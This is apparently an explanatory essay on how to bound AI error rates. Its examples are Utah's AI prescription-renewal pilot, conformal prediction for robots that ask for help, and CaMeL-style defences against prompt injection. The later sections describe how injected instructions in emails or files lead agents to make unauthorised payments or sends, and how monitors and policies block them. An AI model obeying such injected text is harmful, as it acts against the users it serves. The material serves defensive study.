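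Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is under 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The 2,317 might include requests that the system never assessed, such as those for unlisted drugs or those that patients abandoned halfway, and the 72% might exclude them.

The 13 renewals fit the earlier figures better. If 3% of renewals get neither doctor's approval, we would expect about 13 in 430 reviews. If the doctors reviewed 600, the rate would be 2.2%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3.4%. With fewer reviews, both numbers would be higher. A doctor's objection doesn't prove that a renewal would have caused harm. In its own analyses of an earlier batch of disagreements, Doctronic rated the risk "minor-to-moderate" or lower.

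Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah has since added pilots in areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

### Information that neither the system nor the reviewer has

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories objected that the state had told the board about the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that every renewal calls for a new clinical decision, in which a doctor may adjust the dose, look for side effects or find that the drug no longer works. Without that decision, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In June, the American College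 of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

Doctronic's system asks patients about side effects and effectiveness, so much of the dispute is about what information it can get from their answers. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" and that public documents do not show whether the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

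In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy largely concedes that Surescripts data can omit information relevant to a renewal. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but a full health record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses. Some of these could change the decision. For example, a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder matters for a patient who takes a common type of antidepressant.

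The doctors' reviews are a poor way to measure errors caused by missing information, because the reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. Suppose 2% of renewals are unsafe because of kidney disease the patients did not mention. The system renews the drugs, the reviewers read the same answers and approve, and the agreement rate is 100%. Reviewing another thousand cases in the same way would not reveal the unsafe renewals.

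TechTarget reports that in the 9% of cases where the first doctor did not agree, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The second doctor usually thought this unnecessary, and the "either reviewer" rule then counted the case as a success. The 97% figure therefore includes, as successes, most of the cases in which a doctor raised the problem that the critics describe.

The state argues that ordinary renewals often rest on no more information than this. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's authorisation, busy clinics approve refills with little individual review, and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. The memorandum also admits that this comparison is weak, because a pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and missing records matter most in chronic disease, which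 the pilot covers.

As a compromise, the memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health record or accept a free video visit, but let them decline both. A strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The state also points to the harm from missed medication, which published estimates link to about 125,000 deaths a year in the US.

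The defence is less convincing where the memorandum says the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same document proposes requiring blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and current laboratory values for those on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state's slides confirm that one drug has come off the list but don't name it.

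The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot in its reply to the board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It pointed out that doctors and other specialists had vetted the plan, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The doctor's approval is a good answer for phase one, but the later phases remove that protection. By July, the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

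Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the system checks for drug interactions at every renewal and that the company left out injectable drugs for safety. The company reports no adverse events, and the state's status page recorded no reports of serious incidents after about three months. These reports are reassuring about sudden, obvious harm but less so about slow harm, because a patient whose kidneys gradually get worse may never connect that with a renewal.

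### How rare an error the reviews can reveal

If the reviewers had all the information they needed and found no errors in 250 cases, the zero-failure formula would give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1.2% on the error rate. With 1,000 cases, the limit would be about 0.3%, so 100,000 renewals could still include about 300 wrong ones.

These limits are best cases because they assume a clean record, and both doctors have already objected to 13 renewals. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, both limits roughly double. Repeat renewals are also not independent, because the system may repeat a mistake it made about a patient the first time. Pavelle says that many patients come straight back for a second or third prescription, so counting patients instead of renewals, as the agreement does, is the right choice.

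The same arithmetic gives the chance that a review would miss a problem altogether:

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 250 cases | Chance of no errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 90% |

The first two phases would probably expose a common fault, such as ignoring allergies, but miss a dangerous combination of two drugs that only one patient in 10,000 takes.

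Phase three has no cap on the number of patients, although the agreement runs for only 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. How rare an error this phase can reveal depends on the number of renewals doctors review, and the percentage reviewed matters only because it determines that number. The system completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, which is under 800 a year. A sample of 5–10% would then contain at most 40 to 80 cases a year. Even if doctors found no errors in a year, the upper limit on the error rate would be no lower than about 4–7%. If the service grew to 100,000 renewals a year, a 5% sample would contain 5,000 cases, and finding no errors would lower the limit to 0.06%. A small service should therefore have doctors review a much larger share of its renewals.

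All these figures describe average-case performance, and most patients in the sample presumably want the right medicine. Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

### Why testing cannot show a rate of one in a billion

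Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Their usual target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion per hour of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing such targets would take. For a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, a single test system would have to run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take over a century.

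At fewer than 800 prescription renewals a year, it would take more than 3.7 million years to collect the 3 billion failure-free trials needed to put an upper limit of one in a billion on the failure rate. Even a limit of one in 10,000 would require 30,000 failure-free renewals, which would take at least 37 years at the present pace.

The failure rates of several safeguards can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If the AI wrongly renews a drug once in 1,000 cases, and a doctor and a pharmacist each miss one such error in 1,000, multiplying gives a combined failure rate of one in a billion. Butler and Finelli examined this kind of calculation for separately written programs that do the same job. Testing for independence at such low rates is as impractical as testing the whole system. In Utah, the failures are probably not independent. If a kidney test is missing from the data,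 the AI and the reviewing doctor will both miss the problem, and the pharmacist may well miss it too.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe the limit in terms of belief in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no firm view of a system's failure rate, and then watches it run without failure for some time, should give only about even odds that it will run for the same time again without failure. If that person initially considers every failure rate equally likely, then after 250 clean patients:

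chance that the next 250 are all clean = 251 / 501 = 50%  
chance that the next 1,000 are all clean = 251 / 1,251 = 20%

Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps but is not enough to establish extremely low failure rates for complex software.

Prescription renewals do not need an error rate as low as one in a billion, since doctors make mistakes far more often than that. The useful benchmark is the error rate of ordinary renewals, which the agreement's review plan cannot measure because it has no comparison group. The tolerable rate also varies widely by drug. Mistakenly renewing vitamin E will usually do little harm, while mistakenly renewing apixaban could contribute to a fatal bleed. The average error rate across all 192 drugs can be low even when the rate for the few dangerous ones is unacceptable.

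### Changing the system after the review

The calculations above also hold only if the system stays the same, but the agreement calls for regular updates to the safety rules and for feedback from clinical outcomes into the AI's training. An update can break a system that has worked well for years, as happened with DPD's chatbot. If Doctronic changed the system after 125 clean patients, only the other 125 would be direct evidence about the new version, and the upper limit for that version would be 2.4% instead of 1.2%. If the change came at the end of phase two, the new version would start with no reviewed cases.

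Some changes are much riskier than others. Removing flecainide can only reduce the number of wrong renewals. But Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates out of caution. The reviews of approved renewals provide no evidence about those cases, because the system escalated them instead of approving them.

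If the new setting approved all 87 cases per 1,000 that were escalated overcautiously, along with a tenth of the 193 that were escalated appropriately, the system would approve about 826 cases instead of 720. Questionable approvals would rise from 22 to 41, or from 3% to 5% of all approvals. The state's AI office wrote in the data sheet quoted by TechTarget that it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution, which seems wise. TechTarget also cites Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, who warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

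Doctronic could preserve some of the evidence. The agreement requires the system to log every decision, so the company could run each new version on the logged cases and ask doctors to review those where the decision changes. This would catch many faults with little extra review. But the logs contain only the answers that patients gave to the old version's questions. If the new version asks different questions, or stops asking one, doctors have to review new conversations.

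## A robot planner that picks from listed options or asks for help

Doctronic can tune how readily its system passes a case to a doctor, but Utah's agreement doesn't tie that setting to an error rate. Split conformal prediction makes that link by using labelled examples to choose when a system stops deciding alone, and it guarantees how often the right answer will be among the remaining options. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a robot whose next step comes from a language model, in a system called KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know".

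In the running example for KnowNo, a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The metal one could start a fire. No program can check which bowl the user means. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo as limiting the risk of failure without verifying individual actions.

The robot decides in five steps:

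1. The model reads the instruction and a list of the objects in view, and writes four different next steps.
2. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E.
3. The software asks the model which option is correct and reads off the probability of each letter.
4. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. The options it keeps are the prediction set.
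5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Reducing the choice to one letter matters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. In the simulated tasks where the options varied most in length, the robot asked for help 79% of the time when it used letter probabilities and 100% of the time when it used sentence probabilities.

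### Choosing the threshold

The deployer first collects n cases like those the robot will meet, and a person marks the correct option in each. This is the calibration set. The score of an option is 1 minus the model's probability for it, so a low score means that the model considers the option likely. The deployer then picks α, the share of cases in which the prediction set may miss the correct option, and proceeds as follows:

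1. Record the score of the correct option in each of the n cases.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. In each new case, keep every option that scores at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest score is the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 0.88 and 0.07, only the plastic bowl stays and the robot acts.

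The probability that the set contains the correct option is called coverage, and a short ranking argument shows that it is at least 90% here. The argument assumes exchangeability: someone could shuffle the 99 calibration cases and the new case without changing their joint distribution. Add the score of the new case's correct option to the 99 calibration scores, and suppose that no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it cannot exceed the 90th smallest of them, and the correct option stays in the set. The chance of that is 90/100. In general,

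coverage ≥ k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

and ties can only raise it.

The proof does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model gives correct options worse scores, which loosens the threshold, so more options stay and the robot asks for help more often. Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, point out that with a bad enough score the set can contain every option, in which case the guarantee holds trivially. Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, Google's PaLM-2L, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%.

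The formula also sets a minimum amount of data. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th score and the software has to keep every option. Avoiding this takes at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 99 for a miss rate of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. Conformal prediction therefore needs a lot of data to guarantee a very low failure rate, as do other methods that rely on samples.

### From one choice to a finished task

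If the correct option is in the set, the robot either carries it out or lets a person pick it, so the task goes as planned. If the correct option is missing and several wrong ones remain, the robot asks for help and the person can stop it. The dangerous case is a set with only one option, a wrong one, because the robot then acts without asking. The guarantee limits the combined probability of these two kinds of miss to α.

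When none of the model's four suggestions is right, the correct answer is the fifth option, "an option not listed here". If the set includes this option when the robot asks for help, the person supplies the missing action. The threshold can also wrongly exclude the fifth option, which counts as a miss like any other.

Guarantees are harder to give for plans with several steps, because the risk of a miss adds up and each action changes what the robot sees next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability is less plausible in such sequences.

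Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole plan as one calibration case. They score each plan by the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step. They use these scores to set a threshold, which they apply at every step. The lowest probability passes the threshold exactly when the correct action passes at every step, so 90% coverage for the lowest probability means 90% coverage for the whole plan.

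The calibration plans assume that every earlier action was correct, whereas a real robot can make mistakes. But until its first miss, the robot is in the same position as in calibration, and after a miss the plan already counts as a failure. The proof therefore holds for complete plans, as long as the plans are exchangeable.

### What the robots did

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, with a target success rate of 85%. The robot asked for help in 18% of cases when the user described an object oddly, such as calling a bowl a "receptacle". It asked in 79% of cases when the number was vague ("a few blocks") and in 69% when the position was vague ("next to the green bowl"). Its success rates stayed closer to the target than those of any of the five alternatives tested, which included asking the model whether it was certain.

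Ren and colleagues then tested the planner on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the prompt only partly revealed. The other fetched, stored and threw away items in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
| Correct plans if the robot never asks | 41% | 62% |
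| Requests for help | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of trials |

The planning guarantee held in both experiments, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because its physical actions succeeded about 86% of the time. The guarantee assumes that these actions always succeed, that the robot perceives the objects correctly, and that the person answers correctly. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with the physical failures by calibrating on complete attempts at a task, so that a dropped bowl counts as a failure.

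With KnowNo, the food-sorting robot was hardly autonomous. It needed a person's help in 92% of trials to get three-quarters of its plans right. This was still an improvement on a simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total. That rule needed help in every trial to get the same share right.

Later work has focused on reducing these requests for help. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) used a small model, Gemma3-1B, to steer a simulated robot through a grid by choosing among six actions. With a 95% coverage target, the model was so unreliable before training on the task that every set contained all six actions and the robot asked for help at every step. Ordinary training on the task cut requests to 12.7% of steps. Adding a penalty for surplus options during training cut them to 9.7%, and about half of the missions then needed no help. Coverage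 was 98.7% with either kind of training. Most of the reduction came from making the model better at the task, which is encouraging for narrow deployments, where the developer knows the task in advance.

### What the 90% averages over

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues stress that the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, but a deployer has only one calibration set. For a fixed set of 99 cases with α = 0.1, true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution if the scores have no ties. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so roughly 15% of calibration sets would give a true coverage below 87% without the deployer knowing.

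Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by using 400 calibration cases and a stricter threshold, so that they can be 99% confident of meeting the target with the single calibration set they drew. By the Beta formula, they must calibrate for about 89% to guarantee 85% with that confidence.

Coverage is also averaged over all cases, which can hide differences between groups. Suppose 90% of instructions are easy, with 98% coverage, and the other 10% are hard, with 18% coverage. The overall figure is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, as promised. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* reports a real example, in which a GPT model read the notes from patients' first day in intensive care. Its prediction sets covered the true outcome more than 90% of the time overall, but notably less often for patients who survived.

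Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 870 medical exam questions, 145 from each of six specialties, with a target of 90%. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% overall and at least 90% in every specialty. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained on medical text, reached 90.1% overall but 86.2% in infectious diseases. With 145 questions, a dip of that size could be chance. Llama-3.1-70B reached 85.5% over all 870 questions, which is less likely to be chance. Testoni and Calixto blame overconfidence and poor generalisation from the calibration data to the test questions.

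The obvious remedy is to calibrate separately for each group. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, describe the version that calibrates separately for each possible correct answer and so guarantees coverage for each one. Each answer then needs its own labelled cases, so a 99% guarantee for each of the 192 drugs on Utah's list would take at least 99 × 192 = 19,008 cases.

Rare groups may never provide enough cases. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, tested an image classifier that decides how urgently a patient with a skin lesion needs care. It made no serious errors in 42 cases of a rare cancer. By the zero-failure formula, 42 clean cases support an upper limit of 6.9% on the serious error rate, which is above the 5% they wanted to certify. Correcting for the many policies and groups they tested at once raised the limit to 21.6%, so their method makes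 no claim about that cancer. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that, in predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, calibrating separately for each subgroup still left 71% of the high-risk subgroups with too little coverage.

### Errors when the system acts alone

The cases that matter most for safety are those in which the robot acts without asking for help. Coverage only loosely limits errors in these cases. If the robot acts alone in a share s of cases, the guarantee allows up to α/s of those actions to be wrong. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of trials with α = 0.15, so up to 45% of its unaided plans could have been wrong without violating the guarantee.

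*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (November 2026) tested this approach with two models, Qwen and Jais, on multiple-choice medical questions. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, consistent with the theorem. The table gives the results at a 90% target, after a standard adjustment of the models' probabilities.

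| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of options kept | 63% | 78% | 86% | 89% |
| Questions where every option stayed | 25% | 40% | 55% | 67% |

Picking options at random would reach the same coverage by keeping 90% of them, so the Jais sets were nearly useless. Qwen narrowed the choice to one option in 23% of the English questions, and that option was right 86.7% of the time. In Arabic, its one-option sets were right only 78.1% of the time. A triage system that acted on those Arabic sets without asking for help would have been wrong 21.9% of the time, more than twice the 10% error rate that "90%" suggests. Average coverage still matched the 90% figure because sets that contain every option always include the right answer.

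A deployer who wants to limit errors among the answers a system gives should calibrate for that directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a method for systems that either give a single answer or abstain, by declining or handing the case to a person. Related methods remove doubtful statements from free text.

### New rooms and new users

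Exchangeability fails when the robot moves to a place unlike those in its calibration set. Wang and colleagues tested such a move by calibrating in one grid world and running 80 missions in another, which had a different layout and contained traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars instead of keys, balls and boxes. Coverage was 95.1% with ordinary training and 98.1% with their method, so both met the 95% target. The theorem does not guarantee this result without exchangeability, so it is evidence only about those two worlds. The new grid was also smaller, and the types of task were the same.

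New users can break the assumption even if the room stays the same. In one of Ren and colleagues' kitchen trials, the user asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option, so the robot did not ask which one. The user did want the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. In a household where everyone means the middle drawer, the same robot could choose the wrong drawer every time without asking.

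Researchers have proposed several repairs, each with its own cost:

- **Recalibrate.** Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could gather examples with its user at home. Labelling their 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer plans. That is affordable once, but less so after every change of user, room or model.
- **Adjust for a new mix of familiar cases.** *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) trains a classifier to estimate which group each case comes from. The guarantee then depends on that classifier being well calibrated, and coverage tends to overshoot, which means larger sets and more questions. It can't help with a kind of case that the calibration data lack.
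- **Add a safety margin.** Robust conformal prediction, which *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses for robot planning, allows for a limited amount of change. In a simple version, if the move changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, calibrating for 95% still ensures 90%. The robot asks more often, and somebody has to know the size of the change in advance.
- **Adapt during use.** Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, loosens the threshold after every miss and tightens it slightly after every success. The long-run miss rate then approaches the target whatever the order of cases. But the system has to learn the right answer after each case, including those where it acted alone, and it corrects itself only after the harm.

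For a household robot, recalibration is probably the most dependable of these, because it requires no assumption about how the new home differs from the old one. It still does not cover cases that arise between a change and the next calibration.

### Deliberate attack

Coverage is an average-case guarantee, so an attacker can void it. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) measured coverage under a simple form of pressure, unanimous wrong answers shown to the model. With a target of 90%, coverage fell to 73.9%. In a targeted band of questions, it fell from 87.3% to 47.4%, so the correct answer was missing more than half the time. With a 99% target, coverage was about 100% under the same pressure. However, a stricter target keeps more options, so the robot asks more questions, and an attacker can also adapt to it.

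KnowNo has a further weakness against malicious users, because asking for help means asking the user. Someone who wants the metal bowl in the microwave will simply choose it from the list. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds refusal as a separate choice and derives the thresholds from the cost of each mistake. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about an unsafe one costs 2, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If p is the probability that an instruction is clear and the only alternative is that it is unsafe, acting is cheaper than asking when

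20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p), or p > 18/19, about 95%.

Derner fitted the system to household instructions and then tested it unchanged in other settings. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. Its average cost was significantly lower than that of the simpler alternatives in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 comparisons in the new robot settings. It also needs eleven model outputs per decision instead of one.

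By the zero-failure formula, 142 results with no failures support an upper limit of 2.1% on the failure rate at best. Ordinary code gives a stronger guarantee against a hazard that the deployer can name in advance, as with the unlisted drugs in Utah. A simple rule can keep metal out of the microwave if the robot identifies metal objects reliably.

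## Software agents limited to permitted actions

In office software, a deployer can name many hazards in advance, such as sending a file to a stranger. A language model working as an agent carries out a user's request by calling other programs, known as tools, for example to read email or search files. It can write any text, but it affects the world only through its tools, and there are few of them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) counts eleven in the banking part of AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks and attacks for agents. The deployer can leave the agent's text unrestricted and put a check in front of each tool, which can block a payment, an email or a deletion before it happens.

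Deployers need such a check mainly because of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. DPD's customer typed instructions straight into the chat, but an agent can also pick them up from a stranger's email. Constrained decoding does not help, because a payment to the wrong person can still be correctly formatted.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known defence of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to divide the agent's work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which works as follows:

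1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. It never sees the contents of emails, files or web pages.
2. An interpreter runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter hands the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
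4. The interpreter labels every value. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from untrusted text also counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the call, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies it.

In one example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. Suppose the policy always allows reading but allows sending only to a trusted address, such as one in the company directory.

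| Step | Who does it | Source of the result | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | File tool | Notes (untrusted) | Allowed |
| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | Notes (untrusted) | No tool call to check |
| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | Notes (untrusted) | No tool call to check |
| Fetch the document | File tool | Company drive | Allowed |
| Send the document | Email tool | Not applicable | Allowed only if the address is trusted |

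If the notes contain Bob's usual address, the email goes out. If someone has replaced it with an outside address, the first four steps still run, but the policy blocks the last one. The policy also blocks the email if Bob himself has changed his address, which is a false rejection. In both cases, the interpreter can prompt the user to decide whether to send the email anyway.

The document's name also comes from the notes, so a changed name could make the agent send Bob the wrong file. A stricter policy can check the label that records who may read the file and block the agent from sending it if Bob isn't allowed to see it. If Bob may read both files, this policy won't stop the agent from sending the wrong one.

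### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main property control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the sequences of tool calls that its program allows, and the program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can still influence which branch the agent follows. If the program pays an invoice when it is due and files it otherwise, the invoice's text affects which action happens but cannot add a third. CaMeL also guarantees that every call passes the policy.

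This holds for any text in the emails and files, including text written to break the system. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL trusts the user's own request, so the guarantee does not quite cover every prompt. CaMeL also would not have prevented DPD's chatbot from writing its haiku.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly. Nobody has proved that CaMeL's interpreter does, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it loses track of them. They built a small programming language, LLMbda, proved a stronger property for it, and checked the proof with the proof-checking software Lean. In its basic form, the theorem implies that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the agent's trusted actions, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The agent therefore cannot even use those inputs to choose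 between paying and filing the invoice. Many useful tasks need such choices, so a program may declare an untrusted value acceptable, but only in an explicit line that a reviewer can find.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. The table includes CaMeL's published GPT-4o result, as reported in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). It also includes later runs from *SecureClaw* (2026) and from Garby and colleagues.

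| Test | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Tasks solved in comparison | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83.0% (no defence) | 0% |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29.9% | 60.8% (SecureClaw) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby, banking, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 66.7% (CaMeL without policies) | 0 of 231 |
| Garby, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 70.8% (CaMeL without policies) | 0 of 357 |

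Without a defence, 57.7% of the attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. CaMeL stopped them all but lost about a third of the tasks in the published test and roughly half in later tests. The later tests are small or use adapted code, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Most of the protection comes from writing the program before reading anything untrusted. In Garby and colleagues' test, only 5 of the 622 attack runs that finished were successful with the policies switched off. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a step that the program for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment when the task is to summarise recent transactions. Adding the policies stopped the remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. How many tasks an agent can complete depends heavily on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared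 two policies on the same GPT-4o agent, which solved 62.5% of tasks with rules for individual actions and their inputs, but 33.2% with a policy that followed labels through everything the agent read.

Planning in advance can also make agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran teams of CaMeL agents without policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the need for another action became clear only from a tool's result, and the agent's program had no branch for it. This should be less of a problem in a narrow deployment, where developers can study the few kinds of request in advance and write the branches themselves. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*,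 quotes 11 researchers who recommend limiting what agents can do so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

CaMeL also uses more computation, which Debenedetti and colleagues report as 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens. The output grows far more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because their programs have to allow for many possible screens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports 1.6 times the input tokens and 35 times the output tokens in a test on 17 such tasks, at a total cost of $5.40.

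An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is only limited evidence of security. By the zero-failure formula, 629 failed attacks support an upper limit of about 0.5% on the success rate, and only for attacks like those tested. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of the test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached zero by using a second model to remove suspicious text from tool results, and their agent still solved 74% of tasks. They conclude that the test's attacks are too weak. A filter or a well-trained model may fail against the next attack, whereas CaMeL's security argument does not depend on how the attacker words the text. This is the reason to accept that CaMeL completes fewer tasks, though the filter may be the better choice for a system whose worst action is easy to reverse.

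Some attacks remain difficult to block even in principle. Garby and colleagues' agent, built in LLMbda, solved 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the file contained the attacker's payment request, so the program paid the attacker by doing what the user asked. Blocking this attack would mean refusing every payment whose details come from a file, including honest ones. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two attacks counted as successes in the original CaMeL evaluation was the same case. The other was harmless because the agent had only quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the test's automatic scoring wrongly counted as obeying the attacker.

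### When a monitor can be exact

A monitor is a program that sees each action before it happens and can stop it. Amer and colleagues call a monitor exact if it is both sound and permissive. They describe a run of the agent as a sequence of actions, such as "read, read, send". The policy determines which finite sequences are forbidden, and any continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every finite sequence, whether it is forbidden.

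If an algorithm can decide whether a sequence of actions is forbidden, the monitor can run it before each action and stop the agent when the next action would complete a forbidden sequence. Conversely, a monitor that stops all forbidden sequences and no permitted ones can serve as the algorithm. Given a sequence one action at a time, it stops an action if the sequence is forbidden and allows them all if it is permitted. When no such algorithm exists, every monitor that stops all forbidden sequences also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

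To enforce a list of forbidden actions, a monitor only has to check whether the next action is on the list. If it observes every action and can block it, the monitor can therefore prevent every deletion without stopping any run that deletes nothing.

A monitor can block a forbidden action even though, by a classic result in computer science, no algorithm can tell from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever perform that action. For example, a program might search for a number with some property and delete a file if it finds one. Predicting whether it will delete the file requires knowing whether the search will succeed, and no general method can determine that. The monitor lets the search run, even if it never ends, and steps in only if the program tries to delete the file.

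Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks a CaMeL program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a chart of states and uses software called a model checker to examine every path through it. This works because CaMeL's restricted form of Python leaves out constructs such as open-ended loops. CaMeLoT simplifies the remaining loops by assuming they may repeat any number of times, so it blocks some safe programs.

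Checking in advance can also enforce rules that a monitor cannot. Suppose a security team requires its agent to close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. A monitor can block a prohibited action, but it cannot make the agent take a required one. CaMeLoT can reject a program if any path through it leaves a ticket neither closed nor escalated. It then sends the faulty path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program.

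### Permitted actions that add up to harm

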